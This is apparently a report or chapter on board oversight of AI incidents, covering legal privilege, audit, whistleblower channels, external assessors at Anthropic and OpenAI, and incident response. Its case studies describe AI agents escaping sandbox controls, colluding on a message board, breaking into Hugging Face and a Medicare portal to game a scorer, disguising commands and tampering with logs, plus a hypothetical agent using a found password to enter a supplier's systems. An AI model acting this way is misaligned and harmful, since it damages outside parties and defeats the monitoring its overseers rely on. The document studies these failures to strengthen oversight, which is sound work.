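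> *Incident 14. Head of safety, March 4.* At 2:10 a.m. on March 3, an agent clearing old files from a test server found a password in a log. It used the password to enter our payroll supplier's computers without permission and copied records on 1,900 people to our servers. A monitor flagged the copying at 2:40. A reviewer confirmed the incident at 8:15, I phoned the committee chair at 9:00, and at 9:20 we warned the supplier, which has changed the password. A network filter should have blocked the connection, but an engineer switched it off on February 26 to speed up another test. Nobody switched it back on until yesterday, and nobody has tested it since. Forty other agents ran while the filter was off. We have stopped them and read the logs of 25, which show no other intrusion. We do not know whether anyone opened the copied records. The committee needs to decide today whether the 40 agents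 may restart before we have read the other 15 logs.

The committee's outside lawyer writes separately:

> *Privileged and confidential. Legal advice to the safety committee, March 4.*
>
> We have taken the facts from the head of safety's paper. State law probably requires the company to notify the people whose records the agent copied, and we recommend agreeing the wording with the supplier this week. The supplier has a strong contract claim, which we expect to settle for $1 million to $3 million. We do not think California's incident-reporting rule applies, because nobody was hurt. Prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone here intended the intrusion. Their case would be stronger if the company restarted the agents without testing the filter and another intrusion followed.

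The board secretary records the meeting:

> *Safety committee, March 4, 4:00 to 4:50 p.m.* The head of safety presented her paper on incident 14. Directors asked why nobody had noticed that the filter was off and whether the other agents could have reached outside systems. The committee decided that no agent may restart until staff have read all the logs and someone other than the engineer who switched off the filter has tested it. The head of safety will report on both by noon on March 6. The committee's lawyer gave legal advice on the incident. Directors had already received a memo on it. The committee instructed the general counsel to agree with the supplier by March 11 on a notice to affected people.

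If the supplier or one of the 1,900 people sued, the company would probably have to produce most of this file.

| Item | Could an outsider probably get it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log and record of the filter | Yes | The company makes these records anyway |
| Factual board paper | Yes | The head of safety wrote it so that directors could make a business decision |
| Phone call to the committee chair | Yes, by questioning either person under oath | Talking about a fact does not make it privileged |
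| Legal memo | Probably not | It gives legal advice, and outsiders can learn the facts elsewhere |
| Notes by a technical consultant helping the lawyer prepare for a lawsuit | Probably not | An opponent would have to show substantial need and no other reasonable way to get equivalent material |
| Minute | Yes | The company could black out anything that revealed the advice, but this version reveals none |

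Shareholders suing the directors can sometimes obtain advice that an outsider cannot.

The general counsel could properly ask the head of safety to delete a sentence calling the intrusion "a federal crime", since that is a legal conclusion and the head of safety may be wrong. The general counsel should not ask her to delete the sentence about the engineer and the filter. That sentence will hurt the company in court, but without it directors might approve a restart without asking anyone to test the repair.

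### Phone calls, screens and separate lawyers

Lawyers who worry about creating documents often suggest an oral briefing. This suits the first hours of an incident, when much of a written account would be wrong. But privilege covers legal advice and not the underlying facts, whether the briefing is spoken or written. An oral briefing only leaves less evidence, including evidence that directors did their job. Directors who miss the call have to rely on a colleague's memory.

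With read-only access, directors open the legal memo on a secure website and cannot download or forward it. This protects the privilege by making accidental leaks less likely, and it lets a lawyer show directors the full memo instead of a diluted summary. However, directors can't easily make notes on the document or compare it with older papers, and the company may withdraw it after the meeting. The website also records which documents each director opens, so a shareholder's lawyer may ask why a director never opened the paper about the filter.

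Hiring a separate lawyer for the committee costs the most. The lawyer has to learn how the company's systems work, often while engineers are still making repairs, and needs access to documents and staff that managers control. In return, the committee gets advice from someone the chief executive cannot dismiss.

Giving a committee its own lawyer can also leave other directors less informed. The National Law Review describes a Delaware dispute between directors tied to a controlling shareholder and the rest of the board. The court gave the shareholder's directors most of the company's legal communications, but not those between a special committee and its own lawyer. A safety committee should therefore send its factual papers to the whole board and keep private only the advice its investigation requires.

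For an ordinary incident, a written factual paper and a memo from the company's usual lawyers are enough. Hiring a separate lawyer for the committee is worth the extra expense when the committee may need to investigate the chief executive or the company's usual lawyers.

### When lawyers have their own conduct to defend

A general counsel may be a witness to the incident. She may have approved a misleading report to a regulator, told engineers to stop writing up near misses, or settled earlier complaints about the same fault. In that case, she should not choose the investigators, edit their findings or decide what directors read, even if she believes she acted properly.

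A company's outside lawyers can end up in this position too, as happened at WeWork. Its law firm, Skadden, filed the motion to drop the special committee's case and told the court that it took direction from the chief executive and chief legal officer. The committee's lawyers claimed that a Skadden lawyer had earlier urged committee members to bring the case. Bouchard did not decide whether this was true or accuse any lawyer of misconduct, but he ordered the Skadden lawyer and both executives to answer questions under oath.

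A safety committee can prepare for this in its charter by authorizing its chair to hire a lawyer without the general counsel's approval. The new lawyer should not come from a firm that advised on the incident or depends on the company for much of its income. The general counsel can still hand over documents and answer questions, and her deputy can meet urgent reporting deadlines. In the payroll incident, the committee should take these steps if it learns that the general counsel had known about the missing filter since February and advised the engineer not to record it.

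### Proposals for a new privilege

Separating the facts from the legal advice does not protect an engineer's frank opinion about why an incident happened and what the company should change. Some lawyers want a statute that would protect such analysis even if no lawyer took part. American law already has several partial models for such a statute.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects a hospital's analysis of medical mistakes if the hospital reports it to an approved patient safety organisation, which studies such reports and shares the lessons. As Milch explains, courts and regulators generally cannot force disclosure of this material, although the Act permits sharing for research and some other purposes. People who sue can still obtain patients' original medical records. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2017 that hospitals could not use the Act to withhold incident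 reports that state law required them to keep.

The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2019 that more than half of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations, and nearly all of those found it valuable. This suggests that hospitals will take part, but it doesn't show that patients became safer. Milch wants Congress to pass a similar law for cyberattacks. Companies would receive the privilege only if they promptly shared their analysis with a private safety organisation, and opposing parties in lawsuits could still obtain the logs.

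Aviation has separate rules for protecting people who report mistakes and for using evidence in court. Pilots who report a mistake within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, unless the act was deliberate or criminal or involved an accident. The programme does not protect them from claims by injured passengers. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of damages suits, but injured people can use the factual reports written by the board's investigators.

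*Commentary on Application of Attorney-Client Privilege and Work-Product Protection to Documents* (2020), from the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, contains draft wording for a cybersecurity privilege. The draft covers opinions, assessments and theories about a cyber threat, but not automatic logs or scan results. An opponent could still get the protected material by showing that it substantially needed the material and could not obtain the equivalent without undue hardship. A company would have to describe each document it withheld so that the opponent could challenge the claim. The institute rejected an absolute privilege, which would have ignored the interests of people whose data a company had failed to protect.

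The Sedona Conference also proposed letting victims of cyberattacks give privileged material to criminal investigators without losing the privilege in later lawsuits. Banks already have this protection when they send material to their supervisors. Most courts refuse to extend it to companies that cooperate with other regulators, so a similar rule for AI could make developers more willing to share their analysis with a state agency.

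The main objection to a new privilege is that it would hide evidence from injured people. A patient whose tumour an AI system missed might obtain the scan and the log but still not know why the system failed. The developer's engineers may have written the only good explanation. A statute that let the developer withhold that explanation would encourage candour within the company but weaken the patient's case.

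Supporters of the privilege reply that the patient still has the facts and can hire an expert to analyse them. The Sedona Conference points to Experian's case, in which customers could examine the same server images that the company's consultant had used. This argument is weaker for AI, because the developer may have deleted the log after 30 days or retired the model, and an outside expert may need costly access to repeat the failure. Judges could order disclosure in such cases under the substantial-need exception, but if they did so often, engineers could not rely on the privilege when writing their analyses.

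Another reply is that without a privilege, nobody would write the analysis. Interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues support this, since many lawyers admitted discouraging written reports. But the Supreme Court doubted a similar claim in 1990, when a university argued that professors would stop writing candid reviews of colleagues if outsiders could obtain them. The Sedona Conference itself calls the assumption contestable, because fear of disclosure might instead push companies to improve their security.

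It also thought that a privilege would be fairer to crime victims. A developer can make that argument if someone stole its model, but not if its own agent broke into a supplier.

A narrow privilege for AI incidents could still be worth having. It should cover engineers' opinions about causes and repairs, but not logs, test results or factual board papers. A company should lose the privilege unless it preserves the log and a working copy of the model, lets an injured person's expert test that copy, and gives the full analysis to its directors and an independent safety organisation. Until a legislature passes such a law, engineers should assume that an opponent's lawyer may read their analysis, and directors should still ask for it in writing.

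## Checking that the board's reports are complete

A report that leaves out half of a company's incidents can look just like a complete one. It may correctly give the cause, repair date and person responsible for every incident it lists. Directors can question managers closely about the 12 incidents on the list, but nothing in the report will prompt them to ask about any that were left out. Wells Fargo's risk committee could not have worked out from the figure of 230 dismissals that the bank had dismissed thousands.

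Managers often don't know what is missing from their reports. A monitor may have failed to flag an incident, or an engineer may have logged it as an ordinary outage. The board therefore needs information that does not come through the managers it supervises. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI promised its safety committee regular reports on the testing and monitoring of models. Even if those reports are excellent, the committee needs another source to check them against, and it can use internal auditors, staff and outside assessors.

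### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check whether their company's procedures work. At a well-run company, the audit committee approves the appointment of the head of internal audit, who reports findings to the committee and deals with an executive on everyday matters such as the budget. Auditors can normally read any record and question any employee. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to isolate internal audit from peer pressure.

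To find out whether a board report is complete, an auditor has to start from the company's records and check whether the incidents she finds there were reported to the board. If she instead picks an incident from the report and compares it with the log, she learns only whether the report is accurate.

An auditor can check whether the board's reports are complete by comparing them with records that incidents tend to leave behind, such as outage tickets, emergency password changes, customer complaints and legal settlements. At GM, someone who had compared the settlements over failed airbags with the safety reports might have found the ignition switch defect years earlier. Reading agent runs at random is a poor alternative because incidents are rare. At a rate of 15 per million runs, an auditor would have to read about 67,000 runs to expect to find one.

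An auditor can also plant a harmless test incident and check how far up the company it is reported. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tested the first step, detection, at two developers. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Later that year, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. A board that reads such results learns which kinds of incident its reports are likely to miss.

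Internal audit fails when the auditors can't recognise an AI incident in a log, or when they take their sample from the safety team's own database and so miss any incidents it leaves out. An executive who controls their budget can also steer them towards other work. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Audits can therefore help even if the auditors find nothing, but staff who know the date may also tidy up beforehand.

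### Staff reports under SB 53

Employees are not appointed to report what monitors miss, such as a manager cancelling a test to meet a release date, so the company has to provide a channel for these reports and decide who reads them.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, the channel is for "covered" employees, whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers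 and directors.

If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the disclosure with the accused person, but the other directors still receive it. The exception doesn't forbid anyone from telling the accused, so a board should add that ban to its own rules. The board should also choose someone else to run the channel when the accused is the general counsel or the chief executive.

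According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), directors receive summaries of employees' reports. Directors should ask for the employee's own words, with identifying details removed, because whoever writes the summary may leave out something important. They should also apply their list of urgent incidents to these reports. Otherwise, a warning that arrives just after a quarterly delivery could take three months to reach them.

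The legal channel is narrower than the one a board needs. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that only a select group of employees can use it to report catastrophic risks, though all employees can probably use it to report violations of the law. The legislature's summary of the bill, which CalMatters reproduces, mentions only covered employees in both cases. If an AI agent copied records from a payroll supplier, an engineer could not report it as a catastrophic risk, because it would not threaten 50 lives. She could report it as a violation if a colleague had switched off a filter that the company had promised to keep on in its published safety framework, because failing to follow the framework violates the Act.

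OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers anything that could create a serious health or safety risk, lets employees report anonymously and bans retaliation. AIWI's analysis found that the policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, with examples such as unsafe outputs and gaps in testing. Subject experts and senior leaders review these concerns, and the board's safety committee may see them. OpenAI has also said that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that some issues may go to the board's audit committee.

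In both cases, the word "may" lets someone below the board decide what directors hear. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies asked for something stronger. Their demands included a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, according to Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees*.

Even if nobody blocks their reports, staff may not use a reporting channel they don't trust. In a team of six, the details of a complaint may be enough to identify its author. If directors receive no staff reports for a year, they can't tell whether nothing went wrong or staff didn't trust the channel.

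### Estimating the incidents nobody found

When a company has two sources of incident reports, it can compare them to estimate how many incidents both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose monitoring finds 40 incidents in a quarter, staff report 25, and 10 appear in both lists. Staff therefore found 10 of the 40 incidents that monitoring had caught, or a quarter. If they also found a quarter of all the others, their 25 reports represent a quarter of the total, which must be about 100:

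> Estimated total = (found by monitoring × found by staff) ÷ found by both = 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

The company knows of 55 incidents (40 + 25 − 10), so about 45 remain unknown. A board that received only the monitoring figures would have learned of about 40% of all incidents.

For the calculation to work, both sources must cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident. Someone must also match the two lists correctly, because missing a match makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. Most importantly, an incident that monitoring catches must be exactly as likely as any other to appear in a staff report.

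That last assumption will often be false in a company, because conspicuous incidents are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose the company really had 175 incidents, 75 during work that people were watching and 100 during overnight runs that nobody watched.

| Where the incidents happened | True number | Found by monitoring | Found by staff | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that people watched | 75 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
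| Overnight runs | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 175 | 40 | 25 | 10 |

The company sees the same totals as before, so it would again estimate 100 incidents. But it would have missed 120 incidents rather than 45. Both sources caught a larger share of the incidents in the watched work, which made their overlap large and made it look as if they had missed few.

The same thing happens if employees file reports because they saw a monitor's alert. If alerts prompted five of the ten reports in the overlap, the company should leave those five out of the staff list. That leaves 20 staff reports and an overlap of five, and the estimate rises to 160. Both sources may miss an agent that hides evidence of its actions, and comparing the two lists would not reveal it. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

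The estimate will instead be far too high if the company tells staff to report only what the monitors missed, because the overlap will be small. With numbers this low, chance can also change the estimate substantially. It would be 143 with an overlap of seven instead of ten, and 77 with an overlap of 13.

Directors should therefore treat the figure as a rough guide, and usually as a minimum. It is most useful for choosing where to look next. If nearly all the staff reports concern daytime work, the committee can ask an auditor to read the overnight runs.

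### Anthropic's access for METR

External assessors can bring expertise that internal auditors lack, and their careers don't depend on the company. But managers usually choose them, decide what they can see and negotiate what they may publish.

In 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk that its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with important employees. METR could judge that evidence but depended on Anthropic to provide it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees much wider access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they received company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may remove material such as customer data, legally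 privileged information and some details of how its models are built.

*Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR is the only assessor at the highest of three levels. At the lowest, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

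Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. It describes the aim as closing the gap between what a company and its evaluators understand about the company's systems. A board also needs to close the gap between its own understanding of those systems and the company's.

METR's work the following month showed how much redaction can remove. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one CNA had described. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence might help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say this and to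 list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's directors must keep the company's secrets, so they should read the unredacted version. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so directors who saw only the conclusions might be more confident in them than METR was.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These research groups study the safety or inner workings of AI models.

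| Assessor | Task | Main access or limit | Publicly confirmed route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff | None known |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which neither side has defined in detail | None known |
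| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures its monitors missed | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | None known |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Full findings go to the safety committee |

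METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, and it may find incidents that OpenAI has missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) could also uncover more incidents, because it includes a search for cases in which models tried to undermine controls while OpenAI's own staff were using the models. But no assessor has announced that it will compare OpenAI's incident log with the papers its directors received. According to the newsletter thezvi, METR had asked to analyse incidents inside the company, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed work was narrower than METR's proposal. The newsletter also objected that none of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

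Where an assessor's terms are known, they let OpenAI ask the assessor to remove confidential information from its reports. Apollo's terms, which the newsletter quotes, don't let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so that restriction covers the kind of system the public would most want to know about.

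The rules on employee statements are stricter. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects the company against gossip and honest mistakes. But an employee may be the only person willing to say that an incident is missing from the log, and Apollo can't always prove it from the documents it has.

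Employees may also hesitate to talk. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

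Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for approving many of the assessors' staff and choosing whom they can interview. Transluce's terms let OpenAI screen Transluce staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable concerns for any company that lets outsiders see its models. Letting OpenAI choose the interviewees is harder to defend if the purpose is to find out what managers have missed.

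Time limits also matter. Mother Jones noted that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

Money can also weaken an assessor's independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. According to a report cited in the newsletter, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. An assessor that the company might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the assessor's researchers do honest work.

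### Whether assessors can go directly to the board

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI's safety committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so the committee will be able to read results about internal models that the public can't. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it must first raise the problem with its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and the committee and, if that is not enough, take its concerns to the committee directly.

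This is a good model for the other agreements, but the pilot covers OpenAI's tests of its models, not the completeness of its incident reports. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. The committee could ask for a list of the requests OpenAI refused, which Transluce plans to publish anyway, and find out why OpenAI refused each one.

Public accounts of METR's work at Anthropic mostly describe what METR may publish, so it is unclear whether METR can report a finding directly to Anthropic's directors.

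A safety committee can avoid most of these problems by hiring an assessor itself. The committee would choose the question ("Which incidents last quarter did we not hear about?"), receive the full report and meet the assessor without managers. Managers could still refuse the assessor access for security reasons, but they would have to explain the refusal to the committee.

Illinois goes further than California by requiring independent audits of the developers covered by SB 315. A board should still have its auditor check the incident log against other records, since a company can have all the procedures its safety framework promises and miss incidents. Directors should receive the auditor's full report at the same time as managers.

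### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. All three then wrote to the board's safety committee and two other oversight groups.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information about the design of OpenAI's models to a news site. They said that their contact with outside researchers had been part of their jobs, and that the company was still writing its rules during the investigation. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's sensitive email, using access that OpenAI had given her for recruiting and failed to remove, and had reported it within minutes. They asked OpenAI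 to keep Altman's promise on outside evaluators and to set clear rules for working with them.

OpenAI gave a different account on October 9, in a statement that Financial Express reproduced. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing them or anyone else for raising concerns.

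*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security team asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. OpenAI said it had not approved the messaging app, Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. The researchers said they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Greenblatt denied leaking anything confidential to the news site.

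OpenAI has not published its investigation, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, including people who have raised safety concerns. But an employee who follows informal custom during a crisis may not know where the limits are.

Balesni said he had discussed a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible with a board member and a senior executive before his dismissal, so the case does not show that OpenAI prevented staff from reaching directors. But he spoke openly, and an employee with a complaint about a senior executive might need more protection. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in the dispute, but if he is right, the committee could lose reports from both its staff and its assessors. Employees may be especially wary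 of an internal channel if the security team that examines phones also handles some of the reports.

The committee could have its own lawyer read the investigation file and interview the three researchers. It could then tell employees in writing which contacts with directors and assessors OpenAI allows. It should also require managers to notify its chair before they dismiss anyone who has recently raised a safety concern, so that a director can hear from that person while she still works there.

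## Acting on a serious incident

When directors hear about a serious incident, they have to make decisions before anyone knows exactly what happened. Engineers and managers do the technical work, while the board or its safety committee decides whether to trust their account and what to allow them to do next.

### Decisions for the first day, week and month

| When | Question for directors | What to record |
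|---|---|---|
| First day | Has the company contained the incident? | Who believes so, what they tested and what they have not checked |
| First day | Has someone secured the logs and the model? | Who is keeping them, and what the company has already lost |
| First day | Should related systems stop? | The decision, the reasons, any dissent and what would change it |
| First day | Whom should the company warn now? | Who will call whom, and when; if the company waits, the reason and the date the wait ends |
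| First week | Who should investigate? | The questions, the investigators' access and who gets the full findings |
| First week | Which work may restart? | The test of the repair, its result and who ran it |
| First month | Does the repair deal with the cause? | The evidence for the cause, and any other explanation |
| First month | Have similar incidents gone unnoticed? | Which records staff searched, and how far back |
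| Every meeting | When is the next report due? | A date and the person responsible |

A committee can deal with the first day's questions in one call. "We do not know yet" is an acceptable answer to most of them if the minutes record who will give the next answer and when.

Directors will often find it hardest to decide whether to stop related systems. Stopping a test of a model's hacking ability may delay a release, and it delays learning how dangerous the model is. If every alarm stops work, staff may hesitate to raise one. But because a company can restart a test the next morning and can't undo a break-in, a sensible default is to stop everything that shares the same model, tools or network until a named person gives a good reason to restart it. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within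 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

Wiping a compromised server to contain an incident also destroys evidence of what the intruder did, so engineers should copy the server first unless copying would prolong the danger. They also need to check whether AI agents altered the records of their own actions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined from the Hugging Face attack, always on a small scale. OpenAI saw attempts at tampering but found none that had changed the logs its graders and monitors read. The two findings may concern different copies of the record, so a director should ask which copy the investigators are using.

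The committee also has to decide what the investigators should find out. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent inquiries to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. The inquiries should also judge whether the planned repairs would address the cause. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts. A board should also have investigators ask why staff did not act on earlier signs. The people who handled those signs should not lead that part of the inquiry, and its factual findings should reach directors separately from any legal advice.

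### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to use an internal store of software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

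The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew or decided, in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training have reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this at about that time |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to agents using a message board during a test | Staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
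| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the software store | Response leaders, who were unaware of the message board |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests | Not stated |
| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet again and, from July 11, break into Hugging Face | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on July 20 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
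| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents; it stops the tests and tells Hugging Face | Security staff; executives received regular reports during the response |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | Not stated |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops training and running the main model responsible | Not stated |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents had attacked it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had already contained the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

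OpenAI's pauses continued into August. It announced on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it restarted its largest planned training run on August 28.

No director appears in OpenAI's account of any of these dates. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that the investigation and repairs had gone through its "established safety governance processes", and then mentions the board's safety committee only in general terms. The committee may therefore have reviewed some of the work by late August, but OpenAI gives no date and describes no decision. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a timeline with 16 entries, none about the board. Altman is a director as well as chief executive, so a report to executives could have reached one board member without reaching the safety committee. The two documents do not show what the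 other directors knew or whether the committee asked for any of the pauses, although the California agreement gave the committee the power to require safety measures.

OpenAI's clearest chance to prevent the attack came on June 27. Responders had linked the alert to agents using the software store to exchange messages and move through the network, but the staff on call let the test run. Eight days later, the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know what their colleagues had seen in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response.

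If OpenAI had required managers to call a director whenever an agent evaded its controls, a director would have heard about the problem in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. That director could then have asked on July 7 whether anyone had tried to get through the repaired barrier. OpenAI had done much of what it should after the outage, including preserving the store's contents and warning the software's maker about the flaw. Three early attempts to reach outside websites through the rebuilt store failed, but another succeeded early on July 8. Before a restart, the independent test of a repair should include a deliberate attempt to break through it.

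Claims of containment after an attack need the same checking. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the responsible family of models had stopped, but on July 29 they shut down another, little-used version they had since found. A director told on July 23 that everything was off would have needed to know how staff had searched. The minutes should record such a claim as a named person's view, so that the committee can correct it later.

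Repairing the network also did not remove the agents' reason for looking outside it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of those 198 were impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for similar shortcuts. A board that approved only the network repairs would have left those rewards and the impossible tasks in place.

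OpenAI brought in outside researchers quickly, but it decided what they would study. Wijk and colleagues first arrived on July 29, nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Their scope excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs, the earlier incidents in training, and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

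The security firm CrowdStrike checked important findings for OpenAI and helped its outside lawyers. OpenAI is separately reviewing how it handled the early signs. Neither published report includes an outsider's assessment of why the June 27 alert did not stop the test, but the safety committee could commission one.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for other incidents and found that an agent had broken into an Australian government website in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on November 23.

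On June 18, or June 19 in Australia, the agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. It told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

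OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach and another 29 days to report it to Services Australia. It had told Hugging Face on the same day that it made the connection, though Hugging Face already knew that someone had attacked it. Services Australia needed the warning more because it didn't know about the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

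OpenAI also delivered the warning poorly, by emailing an address that the agency provides for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and first noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the notice. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* reports that Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1, but does not establish whether Altman knew about the breach by then. A call to a named official, with written confirmation, would have been faster and harder to miss.

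Kwon apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him explaining that the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting the organisations affected. He said the company had learned to send a warning even with only partial information.

HotNews.ro, citing *The Guardian*, reports that OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to draft parts of the email notice, which people then reviewed. No public evidence shows that legal review caused the delay, and Kwon did not blame it. But his explanation does not rule it out, since a cautious lawyer might also have advised waiting for more facts.

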